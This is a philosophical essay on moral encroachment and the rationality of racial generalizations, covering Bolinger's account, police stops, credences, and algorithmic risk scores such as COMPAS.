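Bolinger can accept their verdict. She thinks beliefs can probably wrong people by themselves, but she deliberately doesn't rely on this. Her account depends on what Sally is likely to do, and a friendly introduction harms Jim much less than an order to fetch a coat. Sally's purpose also matters more than a minute's convenience. But the verdict isn't automatic, because Sally used the same shortcut as everyone else, and if Jim has already had to explain three times that evening that he doesn't work there, her friendliness may not comfort him much.

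The opposite case, in which a belief seems wrong although nobody acts on it, is harder for Bolinger. In *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, Fritz describes Aidan, a waiter who is leaving work for the night when a Black family comes in. Aidan has strong but imperfect statistical evidence about how Black diners tip at his restaurant, and he concludes that the family will tip one of his colleagues less than 20 percent. Nothing he is about to do depends on this conclusion. Bolinger could say that acceptance lasts, and that Aidan may serve the same family next week. But if this was his last shift, her view seems to leave him as free to draw his conclusion as the hobbyist who reads about the Blue Bus case to unwind.

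Goodsell and Hawthorne also attribute to Bolinger a principle called No Conflicts, that an epistemically impeccable attitude must be morally permissible. The principle isn't in her paper on racial generalizations. It appears to come from *Varieties of moral encroachment* (Jorgensen Bolinger 2020), which distinguishes versions of moral encroachment and argues that they face different objections. According to von Klemperer, she names the principle there and says that it underlies nearly all theories of moral encroachment, though not Fritz's. She seems to be describing other people's commitments rather than stating her own.

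Her 2018 argument doesn't need the principle, and taken literally, the two conflict. Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine a psychologist who has rigged a nuclear bomb to explode if you come to believe some innocent proposition. Morality forbids the belief, however good your evidence is. But Bolinger leaves threats and bribes out of her ranking, so accepting the proposition could still be rational by her standard.

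Goodsell and Hawthorne agree that nobody means the principle that literally, and they give a more realistic example. A club has always barred non-white members. Its owner unforeseeably changes the policy, and today Jacob becomes the first non-white member. Jerry, who saw the old policy in force yesterday, takes Jacob for staff and demands that he fetch his coat. They think Jerry's belief is justified, although he wrongs Jacob. Bolinger could agree about the belief if strength means normic support, because a non-white man's membership in that club would need explanation. She would then have to say that Jerry wronged Jacob by making the demand, not by assuming he was staff, even though Jerry relied on race and Jacob suffered the same slight as Franklin.

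### Harms that don't depend on a mistake

As Cassell explains Sarah Moss's distinction, a belief is costly if it would lead to significant harm, and risky if it would do so only if it were false. In the standard cases of pragmatic encroachment, such as the waiter who is only "pretty sure" about the nuts, the harm comes from being wrong. Racial profiling can seem costly instead, since people may resent it even when the conclusion is true. Moss therefore looks for harms particular to false profiling. She suggests that it confronts people with stereotypes that don't fit them, and that they may come to behave as others expect.

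Cassell objects that people often don't notice that someone has profiled them, so these harms may be too rare to support the theory. This objection applies less to Bolinger's account. If a manager assumes that a woman is support staff and so never considers her for promotion, she loses the chance whether or not she finds out why.

Bolinger's standard works best with harms that depend on error. Goodsell and Hawthorne point out that club members should be polite to staff, so it isn't clear that the woman could have made her demand even if she had been certain that Franklin was an attendant. Suppose that the rudeness lowers the value of the demand by 2 whoever he is. Making the demand is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 if he is an attendant, and less if he is a member. Waiting is better on her evidence, and certainty that he is an attendant wouldn't change that, so she is practically adequate and may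 take it for granted that he is staff. The standard then implies that the rudeness of her demand makes her assumption rational, which can't be right.

Adding the option of asking politely solves the problem for the Cosmos Club. Asking would be best if she were certain that the man is staff, but waiting is best on her actual evidence when a mistake counts as a loss of 100, so the standard again forbids the assumption. The standard still fits badly with harms that don't depend on error. Suppose that a mistake counts as a loss of only 10, so that asking is worth .78 on her evidence and 1 if she is certain. Suppose also that the habit of treating Black men as servants hurts those who do work at the club, so that asking does the same extra harm whoever the man is. If that harm is between .78 and 1, the assumption is irrational, because she should wait on her evidence but ask if she were certain.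 If it is below .78 she should ask either way, and if it is above 1 she should wait either way, so in both cases she may take it for granted that he is staff. It is strange that increasing the harm could make the assumption rational again.

### When doubt is the greater risk

Cassell argues that moral stakes can make it easier, as well as harder, to take something for granted. James, a Black American, comes to an emergency room with shoulder pain. It is his fourth visit in about a month, each time with a different complaint, and the hospital sees many addicts looking for opioids. The doctor finds nothing wrong, doesn't believe him, and sends him home without medication. Cassell cites studies in which doctors were less likely to give pain medication to patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and gave them lower doses. Cassell argues that because of that history, the doctor should need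 less evidence to believe James.

For comparison, Cassell describes Jack, a white patient with the same symptoms and record, who arrives at a time of day when doctors are statistically more likely to undertreat pain. The doctor has a similar statistical reason to reconsider in both cases, but Cassell thinks disbelieving James involves a further moral failing.

Von Klemperer complains that theories like Bolinger's only ever raise the standard. But Bolinger says that a generalization may be enough when withholding acceptance would be much worse than accepting it mistakenly, and her formula gives this result without addition. Suppose each patient has a .6 chance of being in pain, and medicating someone who isn't in pain is worth −5. Relieving Jack's pain is worth 3, so treating him has an expected value of 1.8 − 2 = −.2. Relieving James's pain is worth 4, because it also avoids adding to a long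 record of disbelief, so treating him has an expected value of 2.4 − 2 = .4. If the doctor were certain that either man was in pain, treating him would be best. So the doctor is practically adequate about James's pain but not about Jack's.

A probability of .6 still seems low for treating a question as closed, particularly for a doctor. Bolinger says in a footnote that practical adequacy is only a necessary condition for rational acceptance, so she could require more than that. The doctor could also give James the medication while remaining unsure that he is in pain. Cassell considers this reply and rejects it, arguing that failing to believe James would wrong him even if he got the drugs. To agree, Bolinger would have to add the premise she chose to do without, that our beliefs about people can wrong them regardless of how we act.

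## Police profiling and computed risk scores

Bolinger's standard limits what people may take for granted about one another, but it doesn't stop them from thinking something is likely. Officers who stop drivers and judges who read risk scores mostly act on what is likely. We need to know what her argument implies about credences before we can apply it to these cases.

### Which group's statistics?

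Near the end of her paper, Bolinger questions her assumption that the woman at the Cosmos Club has good grounds for a high credence. Everyone belongs to many groups, whose statistics may give different probabilities. Most of the Black men in the club were staff, but presumably few of the men in suits were. Philosophers call the group whose statistics someone uses the reference class. Bolinger holds that a person may match her credence to a group's statistics only if she is justified in treating that group as the relevant reference class.

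To justify a prediction about a tumor, it is enough to know that its size and shape reflect whatever causes cancer. Sarah Moss and others require more for a prediction about a person, because a person may choose to act differently from the rest of the group. Bolinger takes a middle position, and thinks that demographic statistics are often irrelevant but that social or natural causes sometimes affect a group so strongly that a high credence about a member is justified. Accepting the conclusion is a further step, because even a high credence leaves the question open.

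### Can moral costs change a credence?

Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that moral encroachment can't apply only to outright belief, because many offensive attitudes fall short of belief. In one of their cases, Sally grips her handbag as a stranger approaches because his ethnic group has a higher robbery rate. She is only slightly worried and doesn't believe he will rob her. They say that if morality can make a racist belief irrational, it should make a racist suspicion irrational too, and that it could hardly do so without changing which credences are rational.

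They then show that this conflicts with the rules of probability. Victor is visiting a company where he knows that 10 of the 1,000 women are managers. He hears one of them, Joan, outside the room and has no other evidence about her position, so his credence that she is a manager should be about .01. Suppose moral encroachment raises it to .3. His credences about all the women must add up to 10, which leaves 9.7 for the other 999, an average of less than .01. He can therefore be more generous to Joan only by being less generous to the others. If he gives every woman .3 instead, his credences imply 300 managers when he knows there are 10.

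Giving up the rules of probability doesn't help him much. Suppose that for each of 1,000 women, 10 of whom are managers, he can either take a sure gain of 1 or bet that she is a manager and gain 99 if he is right. Betting on all of them brings 990, and never betting brings 1,000. Unless he is foolish, he will sometimes decline the bet, and then he is acting like someone whose credence that the woman is a manager is about .01.

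In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) defend the opposite view for cases in which a person knows only about a sample. Suppose you read that in a study of 500 women working at universities, 150 were faculty and 350 were administrative assistants. Then you meet Mary, who is about to start work at your local university. Your credence that she is faculty should depend partly on the opinion you held before reading the study, and the rules of probability don't settle what that opinion should be. Babic and Johnson King represent it as imaginary encounters with faculty and assistants. If you start as though you had met one of each, you end with 151 faculty out of 502 women, a credence of .30. If you start as though you had met 300 faculty and 100 assistants, you end with 450 of each, a credence of .5.

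Both starting points are coherent, and Babic and Johnson King think people may choose between them partly by how bad they consider each kind of error. In their view, rationality permits someone who thinks it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her to start high, but doesn't require it. They say a person who insists on treating the two errors as equally bad is "a jerk" but not irrational.

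Goodsell and Hawthorne answer with another version of Victor's visit, in which he doesn't know how many women are managers. He picks 300 of the 1,000 women at random and learns that none is a manager. If 100 of the women were managers, the chance of this would be about one in a hundred million billion. To keep expecting many female managers, he would have to suspect that something had rigged his sample. They also imagine aliens who watch him through a telescope and know nothing about sexism. When the aliens learn about sexism, they should expect fewer women in management, but moral encroachment implies that they should expect more.

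Mary's case is less extreme, and Babic and Johnson King agree that enough evidence must eventually prevail. Still, 300 imaginary professors are a lot to assume for moral reasons when you could keep your credence at .3 and ask Mary what her job is. Bolinger's account recommends something like this. She lets credences follow relevant statistics, so the argument about Victor doesn't apply to her account. But she can say little about Sally, because Sally accepts nothing about the stranger. If Sally does something wrong, the fault must be in her choice of reference class or in what she does with her handbag.

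Bolinger later became stricter about credences too. In a 2021 chapter, she requires them to be resilient. She summarizes the chapter in a footnote to *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, which she published under her new surname, Jorgensen. She writes there that statistical evidence adds at most marginally to justified credences, and that over the long run the moral harm of concentrating errors on particular groups outweighs the value of that evidence.

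The word "marginally" is hard to accept literally, because in Gendler's fighter-plane example the base rate lowers the probability that the pilot is right from 80 percent to 41 percent. The claim is more plausible when someone can get good evidence about the individual, because the statistic then often adds little.

### Suspicion, stops and guilt

Bolinger's 2020 paper mentions racial profiling only briefly, so applying it to a police stop takes some inference. Suppose 2 in 100 drivers from some group carry an illegal gun, compared with 1 in 100 other drivers. If the group is a relevant reference class, an officer may rationally have a credence of .02 that a driver from the group has a gun. But it would be irrational for him to accept that the driver has one, since he thinks this is almost certainly false.

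But he can stop the driver without accepting it. Suppose that finding a gun is worth 1 and stopping an innocent driver is worth −h. The stop then has an expected value of .02 − .98h, which is positive only if a wrongful stop is less than about a fiftieth as bad as finding a gun is good. Of every 100 drivers he stops, 98 have no gun, and if other officers reason as he does, they will keep stopping the same people. By Bolinger's argument about repeated mistakes, this repetition raises h, and it may make the stop wrong even though the officer has not taken the driver's guilt for granted. The fault would then lie in his action, a diagnosis Bolinger rejected for the Cosmos Club.

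Acceptance matters more once the stop has begun. An officer who merely keeps the possibility of a gun in mind can still notice that the driver is reaching for a license, but one who treats the driver's guilt as settled will pay less attention to such signs. His next decision may be whether to draw his own gun, and evidence that justified a brief question would not justify drawing it.

Even keeping the possibility in mind may do harm. Jorgensen writes that thinking of people as probably law-abiding leads police to respect and protect them, while thinking of them as probably lawbreaking activates "a very different script." She cites a study of transcripts from traffic stops in Oakland, California, in which officers spoke significantly less respectfully to Black people than to white people. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the severity of the infraction,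 and the location and outcome of the stop. The transcripts don't show what the officers believed, but they are a reason to doubt that officers' suspicions stay as mild as the statistics would warrant.

### From a score to a decision

American criminal justice has long used statistical prediction. As Jorgensen recounts, a tool developed in Chicago in 1933 sorted prisoners into nine groups by traits such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests. It gave the parole board the past rearrest rate for each prisoner's group. Later tools use more variables and more elaborate statistics, but they still estimate a person's chance of being rearrested from the percentage of other people with the same features who were rearrested.

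Bolinger's 2020 paper does not discuss risk-scoring tools, although her curriculum vitae links it to a 2019 podcast episode, "The Pre-Crime Unit," on which she was a guest. One could extend her argument by comparing a risk score to a credence, and a rule that automatically denies bail above a certain score to acceptance. On this comparison, a judge could consult a score that would not be good enough to decide the case by itself.

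The comparison is imperfect. A court that detains everyone with a 40 percent risk acts on a probability, as the officer does when he stops the driver. It doesn't take for granted that they will all offend, but it does take for granted that nothing else about the defendant matters. Unlike a rational credence, which reflects everything a person knows, a score reflects only the variables in a database. Bolinger also allows people to accept things they aren't certain of because their attention is limited. That justification is weaker for a computer, which could keep track of a small chance of error through every step of a calculation.

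Ma and Valton (2023) go further in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* and call risk scores "predictive beliefs," or at least belief-like states. They suggest that such beliefs should require more evidence when more is at stake. For example, a medical program might need more tests, or more reliable ones, before reporting a 75 percent chance of prostate cancer than before reporting a 75 percent chance of flu. They think moral considerations, such as possible discrimination, should likewise affect the scores courts use. They list Bolinger's paper among works on profiling but don't use its argument.

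Demanding better evidence before issuing a score fits well with Bolinger's account, but lowering the score for moral reasons doesn't. A judge who saw a 4 instead of a 6 couldn't tell whether the defendant was less dangerous or the developers had been more cautious, and might make the same moral allowance again. If developers lowered the scores of a whole group, the scores would also stop matching the number of its members who are rearrested, which is the problem Victor had.

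### Other people's records

Many lawyers and philosophers object that predictions of this kind violate a right to be "treated as an individual." Jorgensen argues that this can't be a right to a personalized decision, because a tool with enough variables can tailor its predictions closely to each person. It also can't be only a right to be presumed law-abiding, because a conviction defeats that presumption and people still object to statistics at sentencing. For example, prosecutors used the amounts officials had seized from other smugglers at the same airport to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled into the United States on eight trips. An appeals judge sent the case back because the figures concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi specifically.

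Jorgensen concludes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the law's benefits and burdens. On her view, crimes by some members of a group don't weaken other members' claims against bearing extra burdens. The 2020 paper's argument rests instead on when it is rational to treat a question as closed. She cites it only on the need for a resilient credence before harming someone.

She sets three conditions on any factor that the law uses to predict crime. The control condition requires that people can deliberately change or avoid the factor. This excludes race and sex, as well as circumstances that people have little real chance of escaping, such as a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighborhood. Under the transparency condition, officials must disclose that they use the factor, so that people can avoid it or argue against it. The burdens condition says that if using the factor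 imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, it must bring the same people benefits that outweigh them.

Removing race from the data doesn't satisfy the control condition. If race, neighborhood and arrests are correlated in the records, a program that can't use race will use neighborhood instead. Adding more records won't solve the problem either if biased policing helped produce them.

One objection to transparency is that criminals will learn which factors to avoid. Jorgensen replies that this matters only when they can easily avoid a factor and go on offending as before. If police publicly treat bulk purchases of ammonium nitrate fertilizer as a warning sign, a would-be bomber who stops buying it will find it harder to build the bomb.

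She doubts that tools for predicting street crime can meet all three conditions and still be accurate enough to be useful. She is more hopeful about tools for predicting fraud and wage theft, because these crimes are easier to predict, have more victims per offense, and are usually committed by well-off people for whom extra scrutiny is little more than a hassle.

A defender of predictive policing could answer that people in high-crime neighborhoods have the most to gain from it. The burdens condition allows for such gains, but they have to reach the people who bear the burdens. A young man whom police stop every month may lose more from the stops than he gains from a lower burglary rate. Her later article *Protect, serve, predict?* (2025) concerns hotspot policing, in which police send patrols to places where they expect crime. It begins with the view that policing is morally like defending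 people from attack, so officers may impose proportionate harm when necessary to prevent an unjust harm. That analogy doesn't obviously justify hotspot policing, because self-defense normally harms the attacker, while extra patrols burden everyone on the block, including the majority who threaten nobody.

### COMPAS

The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that courts in several states have used for decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The error rates Jorgensen reports cover only people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 40.4 percent of Black defendants and 25.4 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had wrongly rated 30.9 percent of Black defendants and 47.9 percent of white defendants as low risk. Yet its overall accuracy was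 almost the same for both groups, at 64.9 percent for Black defendants and 65.7 percent for white defendants.

From these rates we can work out roughly what happened to every 100 defendants in each group.

| Per 100 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 56 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 44 | 60 |
| Wrongly rated medium or high risk | 18 | 15 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 17 | 19 |
| All errors | 35 | 34 |

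A medium or high rating was correct for 39 of the 57 Black defendants who received one, and for 21 of the 36 white defendants. A judge who cared only about how often such a rating is correct would have no reason to trust it less for Black defendants. But among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high rating. Bolinger's argument about repeated mistakes gives the judge a reason to care about this difference, particularly if police already stop the same people disproportionately often.

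Even without that argument, the ratings also fall short of her standard. Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a Black defendant with a medium or high rating and knows nothing else about him. The chance that he will be rearrested is about .68, so detaining him has a positive expected value only if wrongly detaining someone is no more than about twice as bad as rightly detaining someone is good. The evidence was far weaker for violent crime, since police rearrested only 20 percent of the people COMPAS had rated highly likely to commit it. All these figures count arrests, not crimes, so COMPAS was partly predicting police behavior.

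Abandoning COMPAS would not necessarily remove the racial disparity in errors. Jorgensen describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people who knew only seven facts about each defendant were slightly more accurate than COMPAS. But they too wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones (37.1 percent versus 27.2 percent), even though they weren't told the defendants' race. Jorgensen thinks the worst arrangement is one in which a high score is sufficient but not necessary for a harsh decision. Judges can then still act on their own biases, and the program adds its errors to theirs.

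### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose asking why evidence is predictive. They compare software that sends patrols to neighborhoods where past crime was high with a system of evenly spaced cameras that sends officers to crimes in progress. Both may send more police to minority neighborhoods, and their mistakes harm innocent residents. But cameras would still record crimes in a society without structural injustice, while past crime would often predict future crime poorly if segregation and disinvestment had not concentrated poverty in certain places. They argue that officials should be more cautious about using evidence to punish or restrict people when that evidence would lose its value in a more just society.

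Some crime statistics pass this test. For example, pickpockets would work in busy stations even in a just society. Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. If injustice explains why a neighborhood has more crime, that is an additional reason to use the statistics to decide where to put better street lighting.

Loi and colleagues don't cite Bolinger, and their test differs from her argument, though both count against the woman at the Cosmos Club. Race was a good guide to who worked there largely because the club had no Black members until 1962, so the woman's evidence would probably fail their test. Bolinger's argument about repeated mistakes doesn't depend on that history.

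The test can also conflict with Jorgensen's control condition. Loi and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts reoffending from stress hormones and heart rate, supposing that these reliably indicate an impulsive temperament. They think many people would find it less troubling than a tool that uses income and ZIP code, and it would presumably pass their test, since the biology would be the same in a just society. But people can't choose their hormones, so Jorgensen would have to reject it. A prior conviction may meet her condition but fail the test. It usually follows from something the person chose to do, but Loi and colleagues suspect that much of its predictive value comes from discriminatory policing and from unjust conditions that push the same people toward crime again.
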